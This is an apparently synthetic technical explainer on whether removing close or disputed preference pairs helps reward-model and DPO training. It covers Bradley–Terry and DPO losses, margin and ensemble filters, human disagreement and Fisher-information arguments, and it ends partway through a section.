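# Does Filtering Low-Margin and Disputed Preference Pairs Remove Noise or Useful Hard Examples?

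## Preference pairs, reward models and the decision to filter

Preference data filtering means removing some comparisons from a dataset before training a language model on the rest. After its first round of training, on a very large body of text, a language model can continue a passage but has no particular tendency to answer a question well. Developers usually fix this by training the model to imitate good answers, called supervised fine-tuning, and then training it on pairs of answers with a judgment of which one is better. Collecting these judgments costs money, yet many developers discard a large share of them before training, often the ones where the choice was close.

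A preference dataset consists of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Much of the filtering research relies on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 pairs. In one pair that is easy to label, the prompt asks how many chloroplasts hyenas have. The chosen response explains that chloroplasts belong to plants and that animals have none, while the rejected response puts the number at around 100. GPT-4, the OpenAI model that rated the responses, gave the chosen one 10.0 and the rejected one 2.0.

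*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reprints that pair alongside some from the low-margin end of the dataset. One prompt asks for a creative replacement for the word "INSERT" in a sentence about adding ideas "to the brainstorming session". Both responses pick "infuse" and both scored 8.0, but one also changes "to" into "into". The dataset labels that version chosen. It is better English, but the prompt asked for only one word to change. Another prompt says hello and asks how the model has been. The chosen response explains that an AI has no feelings and the rejected one says it is doing well. Both scored 7.0, and plenty of people would pick the rejected one.

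Labels come from people, judging models or reward models. People read both responses and pick one, and sometimes also mark how strongly they prefer it. A judging model is a general-purpose language model that developers prompt to rate or compare responses, as UltraFeedback's developers did with GPT-4. Developers train a reward model on earlier preference pairs to give any response a single numerical score. When the ratings are numerical, developers normally mark the higher-rated response as chosen.

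### From a verdict to a training signal

A verdict says only which response won. To turn many verdicts into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the probability of preferring response A to response B depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r(x,A)$ is the reward for response A, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

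Training a reward model means adjusting its internal weights, written $\phi$, so that the labels in the dataset become probable. For one pair, with $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the model scores the two responses equally, the loss is 0.69. If it puts the chosen response 3 points ahead, the loss is 0.05, and if it puts the chosen response 3 points behind, the loss is 3.05. The formula does not include how strongly anyone preferred the chosen response, so the hyena pair and the "infuse" pair enter it in the same way.

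In the classic procedure, a developer then uses the reward model to train the language model by reinforcement learning. The language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the average score while penalising the language model for drifting too far from a reference model, usually the supervised fine-tuned version it started as. DPO, or direct preference optimization, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a language model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty on drift. The best possible language model under that penalised objective is

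$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from the reward of another. Putting the remainder into the Bradley–Terry loss, with the model in training $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, yields the DPO loss:

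$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

Here $s_\theta(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$ is the implicit reward for response $y$, which measures how much more likely the response has become since training began. The chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's is the implicit margin. At the first step, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the same model, so every pair starts with an implicit margin of zero and a loss of 0.69.

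Suppose training has made the chosen response 148 times more likely and the rejected one 148 times less likely (148 is roughly $e^5$). With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit margin is 1 and the loss falls to 0.31. With $\beta = 0.01$, the value Pang and colleagues used, the same shift gives a margin of 0.1 and a loss of 0.64. Implicit margins from runs with different $\beta$ are therefore not directly comparable. The loss can also fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, if the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor.

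### The datasets and benchmarks

Five datasets recur in the research. For Anthropic's HH, from 2022, crowdworkers compared two replies in a conversation. In one part of the dataset they picked the more helpful reply, and in the other they picked the more harmful one, which counts as the rejected response. For TL;DR, an earlier OpenAI dataset, people compared summaries of Reddit posts. UltraFeedback dates from 2023. HelpSteer2, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, has three to five human annotators per pair and only 9,125 pairs, partly because NVIDIA removed those with large disagreements. For MultiPref, from the Allen Institute for AI, four people judged every pair, which makes it useful for studying disagreement.

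NVIDIA's own *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) criticizes HH for weak responses and limited quality control over its crowdworkers. It criticizes UltraFeedback for inheriting GPT-4's mistakes, including a known bias toward its own style of answer. GPT-4 picks the right response only 86.0% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test.

RewardBench is a collection of preference pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the chosen response higher, so guessing gets about 50%. The best reward models now exceed 95%, and Wang and colleagues consider the test obsolete for them. In the maths portion, the chosen and rejected answers format their final result differently, which gives away the preferred one. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, compared 31 open reward models and found that a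 rise on RewardBench from about 80 to above 90 did not reliably come with gains on newer benchmarks. A one-point gain on RewardBench after filtering is therefore weak evidence that the filtering helped.

For language models, the usual measure is the win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The model answers 805 prompts, and a judging model compares each answer with GPT-4-Turbo's. Because judging models favor long answers, there is also a length-controlled win rate, which uses a statistical model fitted to the judge's verdicts to predict the win rate for answers of equal length. The correction can be large. One model in Pang and colleagues' tests had a raw win rate of 30.43% and a length-controlled win rate of 8.85%.

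Win rates from different papers are also hard to compare because the judges differ. Pang and colleagues used GPT-4.1, while Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, used the reward model ArmoRM for many of their experiments.

### What a filter does

A filter scores every pair and drops those on the wrong side of a threshold. The simplest score is the external margin, which is the chosen response's rating minus the rejected one's, as given by a judge or a separate reward model. Other filters use implicit margins, which measure something different, or count how many raters agree.

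Gao and colleagues rank pairs by validation loss, which is the DPO loss on a pair computed with a model that did not train on it. They randomly split the dataset into halves, train one model on each half, and use each model to compute the loss on the other half. They do this three times and average the three losses for each pair. For UltraFeedback, they keep the half of the pairs with the lowest average loss.

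With external margins, a similarly drastic cut takes only a modest threshold. Pang and colleagues put the share of UltraFeedback pairs with a rating difference below 1.0 at about half. Their own counts suggest that the half includes pairs exactly 1.0 apart:

| Rating difference | Pairs | Share of about 61,000 |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 7,387 | 12% |
| below 1.0 | 18,653 | 31% |
| below 1.5 | 30,653 | 50% |

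The ratings move in steps of half a point, so the first row contains only pairs with identical ratings, which give no basis for labeling either response as chosen. The other two rows differ only in the pairs exactly one point apart. Filtering out pairs with a margin of "1 or less" instead of "less than 1" therefore removes another 12,000 pairs, a fifth of the dataset.

Some filters check the label itself. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) applied an independent reward model to UltraFeedback and three other general-purpose datasets. The model scored the chosen response higher in only 70–80% of pairs. The other labels may still be correct, since reward models also make mistakes. The team nonetheless required the reward model to agree with the label before including a pair in its own training mixture, and also set rules for prompt quality and the chosen response's score.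 The first version of the mixture had too few information-seeking and reasoning prompts, so the team restored about 20,000 pairs, some of them under a looser quality rule.

### What developers report doing

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports that its annotators marked each chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the rejected one. Meta trained both its reward model and its DPO models on pairs with the first two grades and discarded pairs with similar responses.

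As models improve, a fixed threshold like that discards a growing share of the annotated comparisons, and increasingly those between good answers. *Llama 2* (2023), which covers Meta's previous generation of models, reports 14 weekly batches of annotation, totaling more than a million comparisons, over which the share of near-equal pairs rose steeply and the share of strong preferences fell. Better models were producing the responses, and annotators had more trouble separating two good ones.

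Strict filtering also backfired for Meta on supervised fine-tuning data, which has one response per example instead of a preference pair. Earlier versions of Llama 3 graded some of the coding examples for correctness and style, and the developers kept only those with perfect scores. Benchmark results got worse. The filter had disproportionately removed examples with challenging prompts, and the developers had to revise responses to some of the hardest ones until they passed.

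NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 rules exclude disputed pairs as well as close ones. Annotators rate each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Wang and colleagues keep the three annotations that agree best and exclude the pair if even those span more than 2 points. They then average the three and round to a whole number. Pairs that round to zero stay in the public dataset but are not used to train the reward model. For example, annotations of 1, 1 and −1 average to a third and round to zero, so the pair is left out of training even though two of the three annotators preferred the second response.

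Preferences in the multilingual part cluster around zero, while those in the general, science and coding parts peak near −2 and 2. The rule therefore presumably removes the largest share of pairs from the multilingual part. Wang and colleagues suspect that the clustering reflects either easier prompts or the habits of the multilingual annotators, who were supplied by a different contractor.

To build the Skywork reward models, Liu and colleagues started from 40 million pairs and kept 26 million. Their automatic stage filtered pairs by whether the outputs of reward models and judging models matched the existing label, with no minimum margin. This stage can keep a pair that a reward model ranks correctly by a very small margin. Meta's scheme might remove that pair, but would keep one that an annotator confidently mislabelled.

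Margin thresholds remain in use. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of open Japanese models trained with DPO. For each prompt, the developers sampled four responses, had a judging model score them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, and paired the best with the worst. They kept the pair only if the best response scored above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the worst. For safety prompts, they used a 5-point scale and required a gap of only 1 point. They also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

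Filtering left about 155,000 pairs for the smaller model, unevenly distributed. For example, a set of Japanese maths problems yielded 2,251 pairs when the model reasoned briefly and 478 when it reasoned at length. One plausible reason is that four careful answers to a school maths problem tend to get the same score, though limits on length and the number of prompts sampled may explain part of the drop.

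A threshold removes low-scoring pairs regardless of why they scored low. Two responses both rated 8.0 may be equally good, or one may be slightly better in a way the judge missed. The label may also be backwards, or the choice may be a matter of taste. Which of these pairs does the filter remove, and would the model have been better if trained on them?

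## What margins and disagreement measure

The answer depends on where the filter's score comes from. It may come from a judge's ratings, a reward model, a language model's own probabilities or a group of human raters. The same pair can look doubtful by one score and clear by another.

### Margins from judges and reward models

The simplest external margin is the rating gap, the chosen response's rating from a judge or annotator minus the rejected one's. Some datasets, such as UltraFeedback, already include ratings. For others, getting them takes one or two calls to a judging model per pair. But UltraFeedback's ratings also determine which response is labeled chosen, so the gap is never negative and can be used to identify close pairs but not reversed labels. The same is true of any dataset where one scorer supplies both the label and the margin.

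Checking the label requires a second scorer. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 ways of cleaning preference data. In one, GPT-4o rates both responses, and the pair counts as mislabelled if the rejected response gets the higher rating.

A reward model gives finer scores but must be run once on each response. If its developers trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss, a margin of 1 point should correspond to a 73% chance that the model ranks the pair correctly. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) cites measurements in which preference models with 100 million to 10 billion parameters were right about as often as the logistic formula behind that figure predicts. That result is an average and may not hold for data unlike the reward model's training set.

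Some teams train reward models on the same dataset they want to clean. Yeh and Li train eight models that differ only in their random seed, score every pair with each model, and remove the 10% to 40% of pairs with the lowest average margin. This requires eight training runs and is somewhat circular, because the models are used to check labels they were trained on and may have memorised some of the wrong ones.

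### Implicit margins and validation loss

The implicit margin, $m_{\text{imp}}$, is the quantity in brackets in the DPO loss. It is computed from the probabilities of the two responses under a language model before and after preference training, so it needs no reward model. The trained model can be small. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 random pairs, about 3% of UltraFeedback, and used it to score the whole dataset. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) uses an existing preference-trained model and the version from just before that training.

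The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words and word fragments). The total can therefore rise or fall more for a long response than for a short one, so part of the implicit margin may reflect length.

Validation loss is $-\log \sigma(m_{\text{imp}})$, so it carries the same information as the implicit margin, and a loss above 0.69 means the margin is negative. Gao and colleagues compute it with six training runs on half the dataset each. These add up to three full passes over the dataset and take much more compute than Deng and colleagues' shortcut. Deng and colleagues needed about nine hours on four A100 chips for two passes over UltraFeedback with an 8-billion-parameter model. At that rate, the three scoring passes would take 13 or 14 hours before the real training began.

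Gao and colleagues used validation loss as a substitute for the "learned step", the point in training after which the implicit margin on a held-out pair stays above 0.4. Validation loss takes less computation, since finding the learned step requires testing the model after every update. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.92 to 0.93 for the four models they tried, so a high validation loss is a good sign that a model is slow to learn the pair's label. It doesn't show that the label is correct, because a model that learns well from the other pairs should also be slow to learn a reversed label.

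### Signed and absolute margins

A margin has a size and a sign, and some filters ignore the sign. Three conversations from HH show what difference this makes. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on that dataset, shuffling the training order each time, and averaged the ten margins for every pair:

- A user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The average margin is −5.86.
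- A user wants help setting up a running routine. One response asks what kind of running, and the other asks what kind of program. The average margin is 0.0027.
- A user asks for a singer's home address. The chosen response refuses and the rejected one offers an address. The average margin is 9.16.

A filter that keeps only pairs with signed margins above 1 leaves just the address pair. Applying the same threshold to absolute margins also keeps the study pair, even though all the evidence from the reward models contradicts its label. The choice between signed and absolute margins matters just as much when selecting for small margins, because the running pair has the smallest absolute margin and the study pair has the smallest signed margin.

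About a quarter of the HH training pairs had a negative average margin, even though the reward models had trained on those labels. To see whether the labels were wrong, the same team had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs. It agreed with 95.6% of the original labels for the 500 pairs with the highest margins, 54.4% for pairs with margins near zero, and 16.4% for the 500 pairs with the lowest. GPT-4 may share some biases with the reward models, so the true share of wrong labels among the lowest-margin pairs could be lower than its disagreement with the labels suggests.

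Published methods differ in whether they keep the margin's sign. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, take absolute values of both kinds of margin. Deng and colleagues keep the sign, and found that a model learns the pairs with the most negative margins about as fast as those with the most positive, although training on the most negative pairs gave win rates well below those from random pairs. So a fast drop in training loss is not evidence that the labels are right.

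Qi and colleagues also use signed margins, but they select the tenth of pairs with the lowest implicit margins. They argue mathematically that a comparison's outcome is most uncertain, and so most informative, when the margin is near zero. The argument assumes well-labelled data with no negative margins. But their ranking puts the most negative margins first, so if more than a tenth of the pairs in the dataset have negative margins, every pair they select has one. Gao and colleagues' filter does almost the reverse, because it keeps the pairs with the lowest validation losses, which have the highest signed margins.

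### Spread, votes and human agreement

A developer with several reward models can also measure how much the margin on a pair varies between them. For the ten HH models, the standard deviation was 0.75 on the study pair, 0.22 on the running pair and 0.99 on the address pair. Across the dataset, too, the standard deviation is low in the middle of the margin range and rises toward both ends.

A filter that removes high-spread pairs would thus tend to keep near ties, and it could remove pairs on which every reward model picks the same winner. On the study and address pairs, the averages are so far from zero, compared with the spread, that all ten margins must have the same sign. The running pair has the lowest spread of the three, but its margins must include both signs, which means the reward models disagree about the winner.

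*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) points out that an ensemble requires several training runs and then several large models in memory at once. Some ensembles reduce the compute and memory needed by sharing most of the network and training only small parts separately.

Yeh and Li avoid the training by using six public reward models as a committee. Each model votes against a label if it scores the rejected response higher. One of their filters removes a pair only if all six models vote against its label, and another does so if more than half do. Both ignore the size of the margins. The majority filter keeps a pair that splits the committee three to three, arguably the most disputed result possible.

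Yeh and Li found that the committee and GPT-4o mostly differ on pairs of similar quality. They suggest that the majority filter removes more of these pairs because the committee's votes are mixed, while GPT-4o's choice is effectively random. But if every vote were random and independent, the majority filter, which requires at least four of six votes against a label, would remove only 34% of these pairs, while filtering with GPT-4o would remove 50%. Their explanation therefore probably doesn't account for why the majority filter works well.

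Agreement among human raters takes the most work to measure, since several people have to read every pair. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) count a pair as divisive if raters chose different winners and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. MultiPref raters stated how strong their preference was. HelpSteer2 raters scored each response from 1 to 5, and a gap of 1 counts as slight. The divisive share is 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 figure covers the pairs that NVIDIA left out of its release as well.

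A few raters give only a rough estimate of how people in general would choose. If 70% of people prefer one response, four random raters will still be unanimous about a quarter of the time.

### Four kinds of pair behind the same score

A low or disputed score can belong to a reversed pair, a true tie, a hard pair or a pair that divides people.

Huang and colleagues give an example of a reversed pair. The prompt contains the plot of the film *Zulu Dawn* and asks what Zulu soldiers are called, with the instruction to reply "No answer" if the question is unanswerable. The plot does not contain the answer, but the chosen response is "Impis" and the rejected one is "No answer".

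The running pair is close to a true tie, since each response is only a reasonable question. A hard pair might be two page-long solutions to a maths problem that are identical except for one wrong sign halfway down. The label is correct and the difference matters. Raters disagreed on a MultiPref pair about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53, and raters differed on how much they wanted to read.

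The table sets out what one would expect each signal to show.

| Kind of pair | Signed margin from a second scorer | Votes of several reward models | Several careful human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed pair | Negative | Mostly against the label | Mostly against the label |
| True tie | Near zero | Split | Ties or slight preferences |
| Hard pair | Near zero, sometimes negative | Split or against the label | Mostly for the label |
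| Pair that divides people | Anything, often large | Can be one-sided | Strong preferences both ways |

A margin is most useful for finding reversed pairs, provided the scorer is right. It is much worse at separating true ties from hard pairs. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), for example, uses the implicit margin during training to treat each label as clean, flipped or a tie. Its "tie" category covers pairs of equally good responses, pairs of equally bad ones, and pairs for which the margin gives too little evidence. The last group includes hard pairs that the model has not yet learned.

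The method can also mistake a hard pair for a reversed one. Cho and colleagues first standardise each pair's margin by subtracting the average margin of recent pairs and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose the average has risen to 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.4. A slowly learned pair with a margin of 0.1 then gets a standardised margin of −1, which counts as evidence that its label is backwards, even though the model slightly favours the chosen response. Separating hard pairs from ties would require a stronger scorer or, for something like a maths problem, a way to check the answer.

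Zhang and colleagues tested several reward models and found that small absolute margins were worse than guessing at identifying pairs that divide people. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen divisive pair has a smaller absolute margin than a randomly chosen other pair. Guessing gives 0.5, and the reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49.

A judging model did no better at separating divisive pairs from agreed ones. On MultiPref it named a winner for 73.8% of the divisive pairs and 73.1% of the pairs where raters agreed on a winner, compared with 42.6% of the pairs they agreed were ties. A filter that removes pairs with small margins will therefore keep most of the divisive pairs, each labeled with whichever side's preference happened to be recorded.

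Sometimes the problem is the prompt. Yeh and Li looked at 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority filter had flagged and found many poor prompts, such as bare greetings, vague questions and a request for product descriptions with no product data. Some of the flagged labels were correct. No large dataset comes with verified labels, so the number of correct labels such a filter removes across a dataset is unknown.

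### Where the signals disagree

Deng and colleagues compared external margins from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model with implicit margins on UltraFeedback and found only a weak correlation, which suggests that these signals don't all measure the same underlying quality. Some pairs with high implicit margins had strongly negative external margins, and vice versa. They found the same pattern in the other datasets they examined.

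By contrast, the implicit margins from a 1-billion-parameter and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model correlated strongly. This supports using the smaller model to save money on scoring. It is weaker evidence that the margins are correct, because two models from the same family are likely to make many of the same mistakes. Deng and colleagues also compared two external reward models with similar RewardBench results. Many of the pairs constructed to have the largest possible margin according to one model were ambiguous according to the other's scores.

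Earlier work recommended keeping pairs with large external margins or pairs with small implicit margins, and Huang and colleagues show that these recommendations can conflict on individual pairs. In one pair, a passage describes Tabasco as a brand of hot sauce, and the prompt asks whether Tabasco and hot sauce are the same. The chosen response says no and explains that not all hot sauce is Tabasco, while the rejected response says yes. The external margin is 6.9 and the implicit margin is 6.3, so the pair is high quality by the first recommendation and low quality by the second. In another pair, the user proposes taking turns to continue a story, and both responses accept. The external margin is 0.7 and the implicit margin is 0.8, so this pair is low quality by the first recommendation and high quality by the second.

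The 0.8 is the absolute value of the implicit margin, which is −0.8 because the rejected response has the higher implicit score. Huang and colleagues score each response by its average log-probability per token, multiplied by a constant, with no reference model. Their margin therefore shows which response the model would more readily write before preference training, whereas DPO's implicit margin would be zero for every pair at that stage.

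On the *Zulu Dawn* pair, the reward model gave "Impis" 11.2 and "No answer" 5.0, for an external margin of 6.2. The signed implicit margin was −5.5, which correctly favors "No answer". A filter that keeps pairs with large external margins would retain this wrong label as one of the clearest in the dataset. Huang and colleagues use such cases to argue for a metric that combines both margins. The example does not show that implicit margins are generally more reliable, since the language model could just as easily be wrong on another pair.

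### One pair through eight filters

In an invented preference pair, a user asks how much flour a recipe needs for 10 people if it needs 450 grams for 6. The chosen response is "750 grams", which is correct. The rejected response explains the method in 150 tokens, adds a tip about storing flour, and arrives at 720 grams.

Suppose a judging model detects the error and rates the responses 8 and 7, for a rating gap of 1. A reward model that tends to score detailed answers higher gives an external margin of −1.2. Four other reward models give −0.6, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.9, so three of the five have margins that contradict the label. Three of four human raters strongly prefer the correct answer, and the fourth slightly prefers the friendlier one.

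Suppose that preference training on other pairs has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 1 and of the rejected response by 8. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit margin is $0.1 \times (1 - 8) = -0.7$, and the validation loss is 1.10. The margin is negative because the responses differ in length. If the chosen response has 5 tokens and the rejected response has 150, their gains per token are 0.2 and about 0.05, so dividing by length would make the margin positive.

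| Filter | Value for this pair | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Rating gap of at least 1 | 1 | keep |
| Signed external margin of at least 1 | −1.2 | drop |
| Absolute external margin of at least 1 | 1.2 | keep |
| Signed implicit margin below 0 | −0.7 | keep |
| Validation loss below 0.69 | 1.10 | drop |
| No majority of reward models against the label | 3 of 5 against | drop |
| Reward models not unanimous against the label | 3 of 5 against | keep |
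| Human raters unanimous | 3 to 1 | drop |

Four filters keep the pair and four drop it. The label is correct, but keeping the pair is not evidence that a filter can identify good examples. The absolute-margin filter, for instance, keeps it only because the reward model strongly favours the worse response.

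## How much a near tie can teach a reward model

Dropping a pair hurts a reward model only if the model could have learned something from it. The usual argument for keeping close pairs is that an unpredictable verdict is more informative than a predictable one. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) gives the example of a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. But a verdict can also be unpredictable because the two responses are almost identical, and then it reveals little about what makes a response good.

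### The information in one comparison

Fisher information measures how much one observation narrows the estimate of an unknown parameter. It adds up over independent observations, and the standard error of the estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(x,y) = w \cdot \phi(x,y)$. The features $\phi$ are numbers that describe a response, such as its thoroughness and its brevity, and training has to find the weights $w$. (In a real reward model, the activations of the network's last layer play the part of the features.) Write $z = \phi(x,A) - \phi(x,B)$ for the feature difference, so that A wins with probability $p = \sigma(w \cdot z)$, and let $h$ be 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. The log-likelihood of the verdict is

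$$h \log p + (1-h)\log(1-p)$$

and its derivative with respect to $w$ is $(h-p)\,z$. Fisher information is the average of this derivative times its own transpose. Since $(h-p)^2$ averages $p(1-p)$, the result is

$$I(w) = p(1-p)\, z z^\top$$

The first factor is the variance of the verdict, which peaks at 0.25 for a tie and falls to 0.0475 when A wins 95% of the time. The second factor, the outer product $zz^\top$, contains the products of the feature differences and shrinks to zero as the responses become alike. In the extreme case, comparing an item with itself provides no information, as *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) notes.

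With a single feature of weight 1, the reward difference equals the feature difference $d$, and the information about the weight is $d^2p(1-p)$:

| Difference $d$ | Better response wins | $p(1-p)$ | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.249 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 2.4 | 91.7% | 0.076 | 0.439 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 0.166 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 0.021 |

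The information peaks near $d = 2.4$, where estimating the weight with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 230 comparisons, compared with about 40,000 at $d = 0.1$. Even the very lopsided pairs in the last row carry more than eight times as much information as the near ties in the first.

Transport researchers Toner, Grant-Muller and colleagues found the same optimum in the 1990s. Their paper, *Anything You Can Do, We Can Do Better*, derives a difference of 2.399 for surveys in which travellers choose between two options. They tested it on staff at the University of Leeds, who chose between parking places that differed in permit cost, search time and walking time. The wide-gap survey raised the ratio of each weight to its standard error by 4% to 47% over a conventional survey, whereas the theory predicted 48% to 106%. The weights were also about a third of their size in the conventional survey,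 which suggests that people answered less consistently. Toner and colleagues suspect that some options were too extreme for people to take seriously, so a wide gap doesn't guarantee a careful label.

### Ties between very different responses

With two features, a tie can be highly informative. Say the features are thoroughness and brevity, each with a true weight of 1. In one pair, response A is 3 points more thorough and 3 points less brief, so $z = (3,-3)$ and the rewards are equal. In another, $z = (0.1,-0.1)$ and the rewards are again equal. The information matrices are

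$$\frac14\begin{pmatrix} 9 & -9\\ -9 & 9\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac14\begin{pmatrix} 0.01 & -0.01\\ -0.01 & 0.01\end{pmatrix}$$

which differ by a factor of 900. To see what this means in practice, suppose a half-trained reward model overvalues thoroughness, with weights of 1.2 and 1. It predicts that A wins 65% of the time when $z = (3,-3)$ and 50.5% of the time when $z = (0.1,-0.1)$. The real verdicts split evenly in both cases. A hundred verdicts on pairs with the large differences would usually expose the mistake, while pairs with the small differences would require tens of thousands.

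A tie between responses with large feature differences therefore determines the ratio of the feature weights, meaning how much brevity makes up for a loss of thoroughness. It doesn't determine their overall size or sign. Weights of (2, 2) also predict an even split, and so do (0, 0) and (−1, −1). To learn that thoroughness is good, a reward model needs some pairs with a clear winner.

This probably explains why marketing researchers' advice looks like the reverse of the transport researchers'. Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs*, found that surveys with more evenly matched options needed 10–50% fewer respondents for the same precision. But they weighed even matching against other aims, such as giving the options in a choice few attributes in common, so their close choices were more like $(3,-3)$ than $(0.1,-0.1)$. Toner and colleagues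 minimised the error on one weight at a time, which favours a clear winner.

Both kinds of tie above have an external margin of zero, so a margin filter removes both. The "infuse" pair from UltraFeedback, whose responses differ by one short word, is close to the uninformative kind. A pair with a terse answer and a detailed one, both scored 8.0, could be an informative tie.

Shen and colleagues tested whether considering both factors helps when choosing which pairs to label. Entropy sampling, an established rule, picks the pairs whose predicted probability is closest to 50% and ignores the features. Their preferred rule, D-optimality, picks the set of pairs that maximises the determinant of the summed information matrix. A set scores well on this measure if its verdicts are uncertain and its feature differences point in many directions.

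They used prompts from HH, responses from three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and an existing reward model in place of human raters. In each round, they used a selection rule to choose 125 to 1,000 pairs from 20,000 candidates, then retrained a small network on all the labels so far. Networks trained on pairs chosen by D-optimality ranked responses to test prompts more accurately than those trained with entropy sampling or the other rules, including one that picks the largest predicted reward differences. Their results also varied less between runs.

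Entropy sampling improved the most when the team allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts. This may be because near ties within a prompt are often near duplicates, which is rarely true across prompts. A reward model supplied the labels, so the experiments don't show how well either rule works when human labelers make mistakes.

### Adding wrong labels

The Bradley–Terry model already allows for people picking the slightly worse response in a close pair almost half the time. Labels can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the rewards, such as a misread prompt or a slip of the mouse. Suppose such errors flip a known share $e$ of the verdicts. The label then favours A with probability $q = e + (1-2e)p$, and the information about the reward difference is

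$$\frac{(1-2e)^2\,[p(1-p)]^2}{q(1-q)}$$

Multiplying by $zz^\top$ gives the information about the weights, as before. *CoAct* (2026), a paper on combining human and AI preference labels, derives the equivalent formula for DPO and proves that a flip rate of $e$ leaves at most $(1-2e)^2$ of the original information. A 30% flip rate therefore removes at least 84%.

| Pair | Better response wins | Flip rate | Information about the reward difference |
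|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 50% | 0% | 0.250 |
| Tie | 50% | 30% | 0.040 |
| Tie | 50% | 35% | 0.0225 |
| Easy pair | 95% | 0% | 0.0475 |
| Easy pair | 95% | 2% | 0.033 |

The tie remains more informative than the easy pair until the tie's flip rate reaches about 32%. A 2% flip rate removes 31% of the easy pair's information but only 8% of the tie's. The worse response in an easy pair should win only 5% of the time, so even 2% of labels flipping accounts for more than a quarter of its apparent wins.

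By these figures, the tie is more informative only when the feature differences are similar in size. In the one-feature example, the easy pair has a difference of 2.94 and still provides 0.28 units of information about the weight after the flips, while an exact tie provides none.

Flip rates are also hard to measure on close pairs. Two careful judges who follow the Bradley–Terry model would agree on a true tie only half the time, even with no flips, so GPT-4's disagreement with almost half of the HH labels near a zero margin doesn't necessarily mean those labels are wrong. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates annotators who mislabel similar responses more often. By default, their chance of a correct label is the logistic function of the reward difference, which is the Bradley–Terry model. Counting those mistakes in both $p$ and $e$ undervalues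 close pairs.

### When training ignores the flips

Fisher information adds up across pairs, and no pair contributes a negative amount. A developer who knew the flip rates and built them into the loss would therefore save only computing time by discarding pairs, at least in a large dataset. Pairs with a 70% flip rate would be as useful as pairs with a 30% flip rate, because the developer could reverse their labels.

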